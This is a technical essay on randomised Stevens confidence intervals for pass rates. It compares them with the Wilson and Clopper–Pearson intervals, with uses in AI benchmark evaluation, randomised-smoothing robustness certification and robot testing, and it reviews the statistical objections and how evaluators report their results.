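The Stevens interval is shorter on average than the ordinary Wilson interval at some true rates and longer at others. With ten tests and a true rate of 0.05, the expected length is 0.304 for Stevens and 0.327 for Wilson. At a true rate of 0.5, it is 0.542 for Stevens and 0.507 for Wilson. Thulin found the same pattern against two randomised versions of Wilson, with a largest difference of 0.018 at 20 tests and 0.002 at 100, which is too small to be a reason to choose either.

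The Stevens interval's remaining advantage over the approximate intervals is its lowest coverage. As the number of tests grows, the lowest coverage tends to about 0.838 for Wilson, 0.898 for Jeffreys and 0.916 for mid-p, while Stevens stays at 0.95. These lows occur at particular rates near 0 or 1, and an evaluator of a system that rarely fails cannot rule them out. Clopper–Pearson also avoids them without a draw, but its intervals are longer, so the draw is needed only to avoid the lows without that extra length.

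### Evidence from AI evaluation data

The largest recent comparison for AI evaluations was run for evalstats, a software package that Ian Arawjo released in September 2026 and describes in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. For pass/fail scores, the comparison covered twelve true pass rates between 0.02 and 0.98 and test sets of 15 to 100 items, with 2,000 simulated datasets for each combination.

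It also used real results, from fifteen pairs of models and benchmarks in a public collection and from six models that Arawjo ran on nine benchmarks. There the simulation drew small random subsets and treated the average over the full benchmark as the truth. These are the results for four of the eleven methods:

| Interval | Coverage, simulated rates | Lowest coverage | Average width | Coverage, real data | Average width, real data |
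|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.976 | 0.950 | 0.230 | 0.975 | 0.272 |
| Jeffreys | 0.956 | 0.890 | 0.202 | 0.956 | 0.244 |
| Wilson | 0.953 | 0.908 | 0.209 | 0.958 | 0.246 |
| Wald | 0.826 | 0.166 | 0.182 | 0.906 | 0.240 |

The eleven methods compared did not include a randomised interval or mid-p, but the results still give a rough idea of how much a random draw could shorten an interval. Clopper–Pearson intervals were about 10% wider than Wilson intervals on the simulated rates and 11% wider on real data. Stevens intervals are about as long as Wilson intervals, so an evaluator who currently reports Clopper–Pearson intervals could expect a reduction of roughly that size by switching to Stevens.

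The potential gain is smaller when measured by the interval score, which is the interval's width plus a penalty if it misses the true rate. For a 95% interval, the penalty is 40 times the distance by which it misses. On simulated rates, Jeffreys scored 0.239, Wilson 0.244 and Clopper–Pearson 0.248, where lower is better. Clopper–Pearson intervals are wider, but they miss less often, which offsets most of that disadvantage.

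Arawjo's simulation makes the approximate intervals look safer than they are because it covers only twelve chosen true rates within a limited range. The Wilson interval's lowest coverage at those rates is 0.908, but none of them is where its coverage drops furthest. With 15 tests and a true rate of 0.0118, just outside the simulated range, its coverage is 0.836.

The real data are also less of an independent check than they appear. When a simulation draws pass-or-fail items at random from a large benchmark, the number of passes is very nearly binomial whatever the items contain. Real benchmarks therefore add new pass rates, but they do not test whether hand-picked items behave like a random sample.

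### Certifying classifiers against small input changes

Voráček's use of the randomised bound is the strongest case for the random draw, because the ordinary bound loses the most information where the application depends on it.

The task is to certify that no small change to an input, such as faint noise added to a photograph, can change the answer that wins randomised smoothing's vote over noisy copies. If the most common answer has probability p_A under normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and all other answers together have at most 1 − p_A, the vote cannot change for any alteration smaller than

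$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. This certified radius grows without limit as p_A approaches 1. Nobody can compute p_A exactly, so the analyst labels n noisy copies and substitutes a lower confidence bound. The usual error rate α is 0.001, since a bound that is too high would certify a robustness that the classifier doesn't have.

The Clopper–Pearson bound cannot exceed α^(1/n), its value when all n copies receive the same label. With n = 100, this ceiling is 0.933, which limits the certified radius to 1.50σ even if the classifier never errs. Voráček attributes the familiar sharp drop at the end of robustness curves to this ceiling. These curves show the share of images that an analyst can certify at each radius.

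The randomised bound removes the ceiling. If w is the random fraction of the observed result's probability that counts, the bound after 100 matching labels is (0.001/w)^(1/100). The gain in radius depends on the draw:

| Fraction counted (w) | Lower bound on p_A | Certified radius | Gain over Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | none |
| 0.5 | 0.940 | 1.55σ | 3.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.955 | 1.70σ | 13% |
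| 0.01 | 0.977 | 2.00σ | 33% |
| 0.001 or less | 1 | unlimited | unlimited |

Half of all draws gain less than 3.5%, and one in a thousand certifies the image against changes of any size. Such a certificate, which corresponds to an upper bound of zero on a failure rate, is false for any real classifier.

Voráček compared the two bounds on 500 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, using an existing network with σ = 0.12. The paper plots the gain as a pair of curves but gives no single number for it. The curves differ mainly at the largest radii, as the formula implies. The gain is smaller for an analyst who labels the usual 100,000 copies. If all the labels match, a draw of w = 0.5 increases the radius by only 0.7%, and the ordinary bound reaches the same radius with about 11% more copies.

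The same paper reports a much larger saving that does not depend on a random draw. Often the analyst only wants to know whether an image is robust at a given radius, and can stop labelling as soon as the answer is clear. Ordinary confidence intervals do not permit this because each extra look at the data adds another chance of error, so the analyst needs a confidence sequence, whose intervals are designed to contain the true value at every sample size at once.

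At a radius of 0.5, Voráček's sequence based on a betting argument needed 531 copies per image on average, compared with 1,976 for an earlier adaptive method. A second sequence, built from randomised Clopper–Pearson intervals, needed 635. The betting sequence uses no outside random number and did better at all three radii in the main comparison. Stopping early produced nearly all of the saving.

### Later uses in machine learning and robotics

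Getting the most information from each test matters more in robotics than in most fields. Vincent and colleagues note that researchers commonly judge a robot's control system from fewer than 50 runs, because each run takes a person's time and real equipment. Their bound is always tighter on average than the Clopper–Pearson bound, and appreciably tighter for small samples.

In the easier setting of their ice-pouring test, an unlucky draw cancelled the benefit: their bound of 0.641 was barely above Clopper–Pearson's 0.640.

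They also used the method to compare two systems, RT-2 and VC-1, from another group's published counts. They computed a lower bound on RT-2's success rate and an upper bound on VC-1's, each with an error rate of 2.5%, and declared RT-2 better if its lower bound was above VC-1's upper bound. RT-2 met this criterion in all three settings. The method also gives the reader a bound on each system's success rate, which a standard test for a difference does not.

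*AICO* (2025), a method for deciding which input features matter to a trained model, includes a randomised interval with exact coverage. It measures how much a feature helps on each test example and estimates the median effect. For any continuous distribution of effects, the number of examples with effects above the true median is binomial with p = 1/2, so an interval between two of the sorted effects has the same discreteness problem as a pass count. A random draw removes this problem. For practical use, *AICO* suggests reporting the endpoints together with the rejection probability, which leaves the draw to the reader.

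Other recent work has kept to fixed bounds. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which certifies image-matching software against evasion, uses the ordinary one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) tries instead to improve the correction for having many possible labels, and finds that only three to five labels typically matter. Liang (2025), in *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing*, warns that approximate intervals can overstate robustness when probabilities are extreme or samples small. This is a good reason to avoid the Wilson interval in this application, but it does not count against the Stevens interval.

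The robotics paper *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) shows uncertainty with violin plots, which draw a whole distribution for the success rate, instead of confidence intervals. It came from the Toyota Research Institute, where several of Vincent's co-authors worked. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) compares robot systems with a sequential test that can stop early and gives credit for partial progress. It reports up to 70% less testing than standard fixed-size methods. A saving of that size is much larger than the roughly seven runs that the random draw saves at n = 50.

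*CORE-RL* (2026) has an aim that should suit the Stevens interval especially well. It certifies a control system for deployment only if the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on its failure rate is below a chosen threshold. To be certified as having a failure rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence, a system must complete 45 episodes without a failure. With the randomised bound, a system that had completed only 30 without a failure would pass on 47% of draws. The false-certification rate would still be at most 10%, as promised, but that guarantee doesn't require any evidence that a system is safe, and a system that had run no episodes would pass on 10% of draws.

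### Whether exactness matters when the model is approximate

Brown and colleagues object to using a random draw to get exact coverage because most statistical models are only approximately correct. A stated level of 95% can then only mean about 95%, so removing the small remaining error adds complexity without a benefit. This objection is well supported in AI evaluation, where the errors from a wrong model are often much larger than those the draw removes.

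Suppose, for example, that a reading test has five questions per passage, and results for any two questions on the same passage have a correlation of 0.3. This clustering makes the variance of the pass count 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times the binomial variance. In a large test set, a nominal 95% interval then covers the true rate only about 81% of the time, with or without a random draw.

Grading errors also reduce coverage. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models* reports that a second group of people checked the recorded results and found a discrepancy of 2.31% in the success rate, which led to a round of corrections. If an error of two percentage points remained in an evaluation with 400 tests and a success rate near 0.5, coverage would fall to about 87%. At that sample size, the random draw moves an endpoint by at most a quarter of a percentage point.

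The count can also vary less than a binomial count would. This happens when a benchmark's problems differ in difficulty and the evaluator only wants the system's average success rate on those particular problems, not on similar ones. The variation is smaller because the easy problems nearly always produce a pass and the hard ones a fail.

*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) fitted a distribution of success probabilities to 1,022 pairs of problems and models. On a benchmark with that mix and one attempt per problem, the variance of the score would be only 38% of the binomial variance. A nominal 95% interval from any of the methods above would cover the fixed average more than 99% of the time. The Stevens interval would lose its exactness here too, and it would be far too wide for estimating that average.

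Hand-picked items are worse still, because they are not a random sample from any population. An exact interval for such a set assumes random sampling that nobody carried out.

The best reply, which Brown and colleagues partly concede, is that the binomial model holds very precisely in some situations. Randomised smoothing is the clearest example. A computer generates the noise independently from a known distribution, the network always gives the same label to the same noisy copy, and the question concerns one input, so the count is binomial by construction. The count is also binomial when an evaluator samples many answers to one prompt, with fresh random numbers each time, and an automatic check marks them, provided the rate being estimated is the rate for that prompt.

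Randomly chosen tasks can also produce an exact binomial count, even when attempts at the same task are related. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) uses this to bound the chance that a system fails all k attempts at a task when the evaluator has made only n. It counts the tasks with no success in n attempts, which is binomial if the tasks are a random sample, and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval from a to b for the probability that a task has no success in n attempts. For k of at least n, the chance of failing all k attempts lies between a^(k/n) and b.

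Suppose 20 of 100 tasks remain unsolved after ten attempts each. The Clopper–Pearson interval is 0.127 to 0.292, so the bounds on the share still unsolved after 100 attempts are practically 0 and 0.292. A random draw could lower the upper bound to 0.281 at best. The model is right, but the interval is wide because ten attempts give little information about a hundred, and exact coverage for the first step does little to fix that.

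Physical tests fall in between, and careful design can bring them closer to the model's assumptions. Vincent and colleagues recommend fixing the number of runs and the rule for choosing starting positions before testing begins. Stopping a test once it has produced enough successes breaks those assumptions, and so does testing while the light changes at sunset.

The objection therefore doesn't show that exact coverage is always useless, and an approximate model doesn't justify adding avoidable error. Dips in the Wilson interval's coverage and clustering in the test set can each lower coverage, and they can combine to lower it further. But a fixed interval can also avoid the dips if it is about 10% longer, for test sets of 15 to 100 items.

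The binomial model fits best in evaluations where running 10% more samples usually just takes more computing time. When tests are expensive enough for that extra 10% to matter, as with physical robots, the model's fit depends on how carefully someone ran them. The draw is most useful in the narrow range of cases with few tests, a design that makes them independent, and a need for guaranteed coverage.

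## Why statisticians reject results that depend on a draw

Most statisticians would refuse the draw even in those cases. Their main question is whether a published result should be allowed to depend on a random number at all. Few of their objections concern the coverage or length of the Stevens interval.

### Two analysts with the same data

If two analysts each compute a 95% Stevens interval from the same record of four passes in ten tests, their intervals will differ with probability 1, as Kabaila notes. The interval contains a pass rate of 0.70 on 60.8% of draws, so two analysts who draw independently will disagree 48% of the time about whether the data are compatible with that rate. Roger Berger and George Casella, commenting in 2005 on Geyer and Meeden's paper, called such disagreement a fatal flaw. Thulin, who prefers the Stevens interval to other randomised ones, also regards this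 disagreement as the main objection.

Under the binomial model, the count x contains all the information the tests give about p, so two people with the same count have the same evidence. The objection rests on the widely held principle that they should then reach the same conclusion.

Following this principle does not make point estimates less accurate. If an analyst adds noise to an estimate, averaging over the noise gives a fixed estimate whose expected squared error is no larger. This is because squared error is convex, meaning that the loss at the average of two estimates never exceeds the average of their losses. The losses used to judge intervals are usually not convex, which is why, as Kabaila explains, a randomised interval can outperform a fixed one. He takes the point from Casella and Berger's textbook.

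An analyst could average each Stevens endpoint over all possible draws to get a fixed interval with the same expected length as the Stevens interval at every true rate. But with ten tests, the averaged interval's coverage is only about 0.917 when the true rate is just above 0.234, the upper end of the interval for zero passes.

Kabaila asks whether putting the draw on public record, so that everyone uses the same one, would weaken the objection. A public record would settle which interval to print, but someone who holds the principle would still object, because a different draw would have given a different interval from the same evidence.

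Analysts can already report different intervals for the same count, because the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson formulas differ. This is another possible defence of randomised intervals, but a reader can see which formula an analyst chose and argue about the choice, and has no such grounds for disputing a draw of 0.3 rather than 0.8.

### A number unrelated to the question

Cox and Hinkley's 1974 textbook, quoted by Kabaila, dismisses this kind of randomisation as "a mathematical artifice". Kabaila also cites a more specific objection, made in a textbook by Kiefer and a paper by Korn, both from 1987, that the random number has no relation to the problem under study. In a borderline case like the ice-pouring robot's, one robot could pass and another fail with the same record, and the random number would be the only explanation for the engineer whose robot failed.

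Ramdas and Manole (2023), in *Randomized and exchangeable improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's inequalities*, answer that a fixed cut-off is arbitrary too. They work with e-values, which measure the evidence against a hypothesis and average at most 1 if it is true. By Markov's inequality, the e-value for a true hypothesis reaches 20 at most 5% of the time, so the usual 5% test rejects at 20 or above but not at 19.999. Their randomised test rejects when the e-value is at least 20U, where U is uniform between 0 and 1. Below 20, the chance of rejection is then proportional to the e-value, so a value of 10 leads to rejection half the time and 19.999 almost always. The error rate is still at most 5%.

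The same reasoning applies to the Stevens interval. After four passes out of ten, a rate of 0.70 is a borderline case, and 60.8% measures how borderline it is. This is a good reason to report the 60.8%, as a fuzzy interval does, but a weaker reason to use it to decide at random whether the printed interval includes 0.70.

The method also does not need unpredictable numbers. Kabaila shows that over a long series of independent evaluations, a suitable fixed sequence of values for u gives the same proportion of correct intervals as random draws. The sequence could step evenly through the range from 0 to 1. He suspects that practitioners would find this more alarming than a random draw, and that the alarm would grow as the pattern became more obvious. But a randomly drawn u is equally unrelated to the system under test, and the pattern only makes this easier to see.

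### Conditioning on the draw

Kabaila adds an objection based on ancillary statistics, quantities whose distribution does not depend on the unknown rate. Many statisticians, following R. A. Fisher, hold that an analyst should treat such a quantity as fixed at its observed value.

Yates (1984), in *Tests of Significance for 2 x 2 Contingency Tables*, explains the idea with a card game. A dealer deals five cards from each of two shuffled packs, and a player bets that the first hand has at least three more red cards than the second. The chance of winning is about 0.055. If the dealer first reveals how many of the ten cards are red, the chance becomes 0.103 for five red cards, 0.024 for six and zero for two. The total doesn't reveal which hand has more red cards, but a sensible player would bet only when it was favourable.

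In the Stevens interval, the draw plays the part of the revealed total. The interval depends on Z = X + U, the count plus the draw. Anyone who knows Z can recover both, since the whole part is the count and the fraction is the draw. The draw is uniform whatever the pass rate, so it is ancillary. Before conditioning, the probability behind the upper endpoint is

$$P(Z \le x+u \mid p) = P(X < x \mid p) + u\,P(X = x \mid p)$$

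Once U is fixed at its observed value u, Z is at most x + u exactly when X is at most x. The probability becomes

$$P(Z \le x+u \mid U = u,\, p) = P(X \le x \mid p)$$

and in the same way, for the lower endpoint,

$$P(Z \ge x+u \mid U = u,\, p) = P(X \ge x \mid p)$$

The draw has disappeared from the right-hand sides. Setting each of them equal to α/2 gives the Clopper–Pearson interval.

The stakes are easier to see in the earlier example of ten tests and a true rate of 0.30. The 95% coverage is an average over three ranges of the draw:

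| Draw | Share of draws | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.608 | 60.8% | 0.961 |
| 0.608 to 0.885 | 27.7% | 0.924 |
| Above 0.885 | 11.5% | 0.953 |

An analyst who has drawn 0.7 and still claims 95% is averaging over draws that did not happen.

Usually nobody can exploit this, because which draws are favourable depends on the unknown rate. The exception is an extreme draw after an extreme count. If a very low draw puts the upper bound on a failure rate at zero, for example, anyone could safely bet that the true rate is higher.

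The weight of this objection depends on an old dispute about what a confidence level is for. Yates blamed the dispute on Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who required a test's stated level to equal its rate of false rejections in repeated sampling. Someone who accepts that requirement will think the Clopper–Pearson interval has a defect that the draw fixes. Yates rejected the requirement and also objected to fixed levels such as 5%, so on his view there is no defect to fix. He was defending Fisher's exact test against critics who call it conservative because it rejects less often than its nominal level suggests.

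A defender of the draw can reply that strict conditioning would rule out too much. In a trial of a new serum, another of Yates's examples, the probabilities come from the random choice of whom to inoculate. The distribution of that choice doesn't depend on whether the serum works, so the choice is ancillary too. If the serum has no effect, conditioning on the choice would leave nothing random in the trial, and the test would have no basis. Fisher's followers therefore need a reason to condition on the Stevens draw but not on the choice of whom to inoculate. The obvious reason is that the choice helps to produce the data, while the draw comes afterwards.

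### A 90% interval inside an 89% interval

Stevens himself noted the paradox that one analyst's 90% interval can lie inside another's 89% interval, although both have the same data. Take a system with no failures in 100 tests. An analyst who wants a 90% interval and draws 0.3 gets a range from 0 to 1.78%. A colleague who wants an 89% interval and draws 0.8 gets 0 to 2.64%. The first interval is narrower despite its higher confidence level. With these data and independent draws, the 90% interval lies inside the 89% interval in about 40% of such pairs.

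For two-sided intervals, the paradox occurs only at counts of 0 and n, provided each analyst uses one draw for both endpoints. With equal draws, the 90% interval contains the 89% one. If the draw for the 90% interval is higher, its upper endpoint moves further out, and if the draw is lower, its lower endpoint does. At counts between 0 and n, one end of the 90% interval therefore always lies outside the 89% interval. The paradox can occur at these counts too if the analysts use separate draws for the two endpoints or report one-sided bounds.

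It is unsurprising that one analyst's 90% interval lies inside the other's 89% interval if the draw u counts as data. The observation is then x + u, so the two analysts have different data, and intervals from different samples can nest this way. But statisticians who argue from ancillarity deny that the draw is data, so this explanation does not answer their objection.

### Stevens's defence and Pearson's forecast

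In 1950 Stevens defended the draw as replacing one uncertainty with another. The draw adds an extra random element to the endpoints, but users of the Stevens interval know that they will be wrong the stated proportion of the time, whereas users of the Clopper–Pearson interval do not know its actual coverage.

Ramdas and Manole make a similar argument for their own randomised intervals. Over many unrelated problems, at least 95% of the intervals contain the true value, just as with fixed intervals. They think the argument is strongest when software constructs thousands of intervals without human involvement. An evaluation report with one headline interval is a harder case, since its author could draw again after a disappointing result.

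Egon Pearson, also writing in 1950, predicted that the objections would fade. Scientists had once resisted randomised experiments too, and had come to accept them.

Statisticians still raise these objections over 75 years later. For example, the 2025 clinical trials paper *Leveraging External Data for Testing Experimental Therapies with Biomarker Interactions* derives a randomised test and proves that no other test at the same level has a higher average chance of detecting an effect, given prior beliefs about the treatment. It then modifies the test to remove the randomisation, partly because "randomized tests are rarely used in practice".

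Pearson overlooked in his analogy how much more randomisation offers in an experiment than in a Stevens interval. Random assignment protects a trial against differences between patients that nobody has thought to measure, and no later analysis can fully replace that protection. The assignment happens once, before the results exist, and everyone who analyses the trial works from it. The Stevens draw comes after the results, is easy to repeat, and offers only exact coverage and a modestly shorter interval.

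### The comparison with the bootstrap

Defenders of the draw sometimes point out that statisticians already rely on random numbers. The bootstrap resamples the observed results to see how much an estimate varies. Permutation tests shuffle the data to see how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. Markov chain Monte Carlo samples from a probability distribution using a long random walk. Two analysts who run any of these methods on the same data will get slightly different answers.

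Thulin replies that for these methods, more computing can make the difference as small as anyone likes. Suppose a permutation test would give a p-value of 0.05 if the analyst tried every possible reordering. The standard error of the estimated p-value is about 0.007 with 1,000 random reorderings and 0.0007 with 100,000. With the Stevens interval, the draw has a minimum effect for each number of tests n, and only running more tests can reduce it.

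An analyst could try to remove the randomness by making many draws and averaging. For any candidate rate, the Stevens method computes the p-value P(X < x) + u·P(X = x). Its average over all draws is

$$P(X < x) + \tfrac12 P(X = x)$$

which is the mid-p value. The result no longer depends on luck, but the coverage guarantee has gone too. A general rule restores it: twice the average of several valid p-values is always a valid p-value, however they depend on one another. Doubling gives

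$$2P(X < x) + P(X = x) = P(X < x) + P(X \le x)$$

This p-value is never smaller than the Clopper–Pearson p-value, P(X ≤ x), so the analyst would end up with an interval at least as wide as the Clopper–Pearson interval, which the draw was meant to improve.

Ramdas and Manole found an exact cancellation for e-values. If E is an e-value, 1/E is a valid p-value, and so is the smaller U/E. The average of U/E over many draws tends to half of 1/E, and the doubling rule brings it back to 1/E, so removing the randomness also removes the gain in power.

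They distinguish three reasons for using outside randomness:

| Reason | Examples |
|---|---|
| To save computation | Sampling some of the reorderings in a permutation test; checking ballots in random order so that an election audit can stop early |
| To do what is otherwise essentially impossible | Differential privacy, which adds noise to published statistics to protect individuals; the bootstrap; Markov chain Monte Carlo |
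| To gain power | Randomising the p-value of a permutation test; their own inequalities |

The Stevens draw belongs in the last row, so its randomness differs from the bootstrap's in purpose as well as size. The bootstrap uses random numbers to approximate a fixed answer that is too hard to calculate directly.

A method can be acceptable even if its randomness cannot be removed. Ramdas and Manole list differential privacy among the procedures that more computing cannot make deterministic. People accept its noise because no deterministic procedure can guarantee privacy. The Stevens draw is harder to defend because an interval that needs no draw is usually good enough.

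Randomness can also average out across many hypotheses. In *Randomized p-values for multiple testing and their application in replicability analysis*, Hoang and Dickhaus (2019) estimate the share of true hypotheses in a large set, where a hypothesis might be that a biological marker has no replicable link to a disease. Their method counts large p-values and works best when the p-values of true hypotheses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Ordinary p-values are often too large for this. When the estimate for a hypothesis is consistent with that hypothesis, they replace its p-value with a random number. In simulations, this typically made the estimated share much more accurate. But they consider randomised p-values unsuitable for final decisions about individual hypotheses because nobody can reproduce the p-values.

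### Recent methods that accept a draw

Some statisticians have nevertheless returned to outside randomness, mostly for problems where it helps more than it does for a pass rate. Ramdas and Wang (2025) cover randomised tests in their textbook, *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*. *Induced replication and the assessment of models* (2026) discusses a method by Battey, Rasines and Tang that uses the same data to narrow the choice of models and then to find the set compatible with the data. To guard against this reuse, statisticians usually split the sample and use one part for each step. The method uses an external source of randomness instead, although it relies on normally distributed outcomes.

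Randomising can shorten an interval substantially. Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval for the mean of bounded data, and the randomised version of Ramdas and Manole is about 14% shorter on average at the 95% level. That percentage is the same at every sample size, while the Stevens interval's advantage over Clopper–Pearson shrinks as the number of tests grows. But luck also affects the Hoeffding interval by the same proportion at every sample size, and one draw in twenty makes it more than 40% shorter.

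Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026) make randomisation optional in *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data*. Their interval for a mean uses two uniform draws, but an analyst can set both to 1 instead. In their simulations, the randomised version gave the shortest intervals yet. The fixed version was competitive with the best earlier method and, unlike that method, does not require independent observations. An evaluator who declines the draws therefore still gets most of the benefit of the new method.

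To prevent absurdly short intervals, Ramdas and Manole suggest limiting how much the draw can shorten them. For a one-sided Stevens bound, an analyst could similarly decide in advance to replace any draw below 1/2 with 1/2. A larger draw counts more of the observed result's probability, which can only raise an upper bound, so the coverage would be at least 95% rather than exactly 95%. After no failures in 100 tests, the bound on the failure rate would always lie between 2.28% and 2.95%, and could never be zero.

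## What readers of AI evaluation reports are expected to be able to reproduce

Limiting the draw makes absurd intervals rarer, but two analysts with the same count can still report different intervals. The loss to the reader of an evaluation report depends on how much the reader could have reproduced without the draw, which for many AI evaluations is very little.

### Four ways to check a result

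People use the word "reproducible" for at least four different checks:

| Check | What the reader needs | What a Stevens draw changes |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the interval from the printed data | The count, the number of tests, the nominal level and the formula | The reader also needs u |
| Confirm that the draw was fair | Evidence of how the evaluator obtained u | Fixed intervals do not need this check |
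| Rerun the evaluation on the same tests | The system, the tests, the settings and the grader | The count is unaffected, but a fresh draw gives a different interval |
| Replicate it on new tests | A source of comparable tests | As for a rerun |

Recomputing a Stevens interval is easy if the report prints x, n, α and u. Three lines of Python are enough:

```python
from scipy.stats import binom; from scipy.optimize import brentq
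G = lambda p: (1 - u) * binom.cdf(x - 1, n, p) + u * binom.cdf(x, n, p)
print([brentq(lambda p: G(p) - t, 0, 1) for t in (1 - alpha/2, alpha/2)])
```

For four passes out of ten, with u = 1/2 and α = 0.05, they print 0.142 and 0.709. They work for any count from 1 to n − 1, but at 0 or n an equation may have no solution, so the longer program given earlier is safer.

The evaluator should print the draw, u, in full. Suppose a system has no failures in 100 tests and the report rounds the draw to 0.06. The actual draw could be anywhere from 0.055 to 0.065, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate could be anywhere from 0.10% to 0.26%.

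A reader may also be unable to reproduce a fixed interval if the report leaves out the formula. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the Canadian government's department for innovation and industry, gives 74% to 89% as the 95% interval for 83 correct answers out of 100, without naming the method. The Wilson formula gives those figures, while Clopper–Pearson gives 74% to 90% and Wald gives 76% to 90%. The Stevens interval for the same count ranges from 74.2%–89.0% to 75.3%–89.8%, depending on the draw. Not knowing the draw leaves the reader about as uncertain of the endpoints here as not knowing the formula, but a reader can try the three fixed formulas and see which one fits.

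It is much harder to confirm that the draw was fair. A fair draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a single value can't show whether someone picked it by hand. A report with many intervals provides slightly more evidence. If ten upper bounds on failure rates all used draws below 1/2, which make the bounds look better, a reader could calculate that fair draws would do this only about one time in a thousand. Readers can't run this check on a report with one headline interval, and the three lines of code will reproduce that interval whether the draw was fair or hand-picked.

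Ordinary evaluations also contain random choices that readers take on trust, such as which prompts the evaluator sampled from a larger pool. The Stevens interval adds another, which the evaluator makes after learning the count.

Someone who reruns an evaluation should compare counts rather than intervals. If both runs give 83 out of 100, the second has reproduced the result exactly, although a fresh random draw will almost certainly change the interval's endpoints. To compare intervals as well, the second analyst can put the published draw, u, into the formula.

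With new tests, even the count should differ, and readers tend to expect too much agreement. ISED describes a confidence interval as the range of scores to expect from a repeat with similar questions. The interval is too narrow for that, because both scores vary. With two large test sets of equal size, the new score falls inside the old 95% interval only about five times in six, so a score outside it is weak evidence that anything was wrong with the original.

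### What official guidance asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of its practices for automated benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. The accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, invited comments until 31 March and describes adoption as voluntary. In July, an international network of government AI institutes still cited the draft in its own guidance.

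Arawjo points out in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that NIST and the Canadian institute both ask evaluators for confidence intervals but do not recommend a method for small test sets. An evaluator with ten tests could satisfy either request with a Wald interval or a Stevens interval.

NIST covers statistical methods separately in AI 800-3, which argues for generalised linear mixed models and illustrates them with 22 language models on three benchmarks. Mixed models can allow for some questions being harder than others, and they address a larger problem than coverage oscillation. They are also harder to recompute, because a reader needs every system's result on every question to refit them, rather than the four numbers needed for a Stevens interval.

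The July guidance is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), written for outside evaluators by a network with ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Its demands and ISED's compare as follows:

| Subject | The network | ISED |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | "appropriate uncertainty quantification", such as standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals | "almost all evaluations should include confidence intervals" |
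| Code and settings | Record "model version, provider, code commit hash, and all relevant protocol settings" | Give the equation or code for the measure, the model version and the settings |
| Item-level results | Retain full logs, including the grader's | Describe the dataset; hold back a large part of the test set |
| Seeds | No requirement | No requirement |
| Randomised intervals | No mention | No mention |

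The network's guidance mentions uncertainty in one sentence, in a list of common problems under the heading of debugging, and leaves the interpretation of results out of scope. It tells evaluators to retain their logs but does not require publishing them. An evaluator could therefore follow the guidance completely without giving readers any data to recount.

Neither document rules out a random draw, and neither explicitly requires an evaluator to report u. A strict reader could argue that u is one of the "relevant protocol settings", but that phrase refers to things like prompt templates and scoring rules.

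The network recommends reserving most of the items, typically 70–80%, for adjusting prompts and settings, and using only the rest for the reported result. This affects whether a Stevens interval is suitable, because a benchmark of 100 items then leaves only 20 to 30 for the reported result. At that size, the random draw can move an endpoint by roughly three to five percentage points, but the gain over Clopper–Pearson is also most useful.

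The other recommendation is to run several trials of each item. Four attempts at each of 25 items are clustered, like several questions about one passage, so the Stevens interval loses its exact coverage for the success rate on items of that kind.

Academic rules address the issue more closely, though not directly. Under the paper checklist of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, authors state whether their error bars are suitable and correctly defined, and should explain which source of variation the bars capture and how they calculated them. An author who used a Stevens interval would have to disclose the draw to complete the checklist honestly. Medical journal editors have an older standard, under which authors describe their statistical methods in enough detail for a knowledgeable reader with the original data to verify the results, so a paper with a Stevens interval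 meets it only by reporting u.

### What evaluators print

Most benchmark papers do not report an interval at all. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmark articles and found that few did any statistical testing. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), that review found that 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The articles came from six major venues between 2018 and 2024, so the review may have missed benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it cannot show whether practice has improved since.

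It also found that 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever items were easy to get. It is unclear what replicating those benchmarks on new tests would involve, because there is no defined population to draw the tests from.

According to Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, model developers now print error bars more often, but readers often cannot tell what the bars represent. Most extend one standard error either way, which under a normal approximation makes them 68% intervals, about half as wide as 95% intervals. Scale AI's leaderboard calls its bars only a "range". METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, was the only organisation Arawjo had come across that printed labelled 95% intervals.

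Anthropic labelled one set of error bars as coming from bootstrap sampling "within problems", but didn't say whether they were standard errors or confidence intervals. If the resampling covered only repeated attempts at the same problems, the bars show how much the score would vary between reruns on those problems, and would be too short for a reader who wants to know how the model would do on new ones.

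Software is part of the cause. At the time of Arawjo's paper on evalstats, the industry tools Weave and promptfoo offered no measure of uncertainty.

The settings needed to rerun an evaluation are missing even more often. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They checked each combination of model, benchmark and metric for a short list of these settings. At least one was missing from 96.5% of the combinations. Temperature was missing from 93.9%, and maximum output length from 95.6%.

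For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, the collection had results from both the developer and another party. The other parties supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers supplied none. The list of basic settings doesn't include seeds, so these figures make reporting look more complete than it is.

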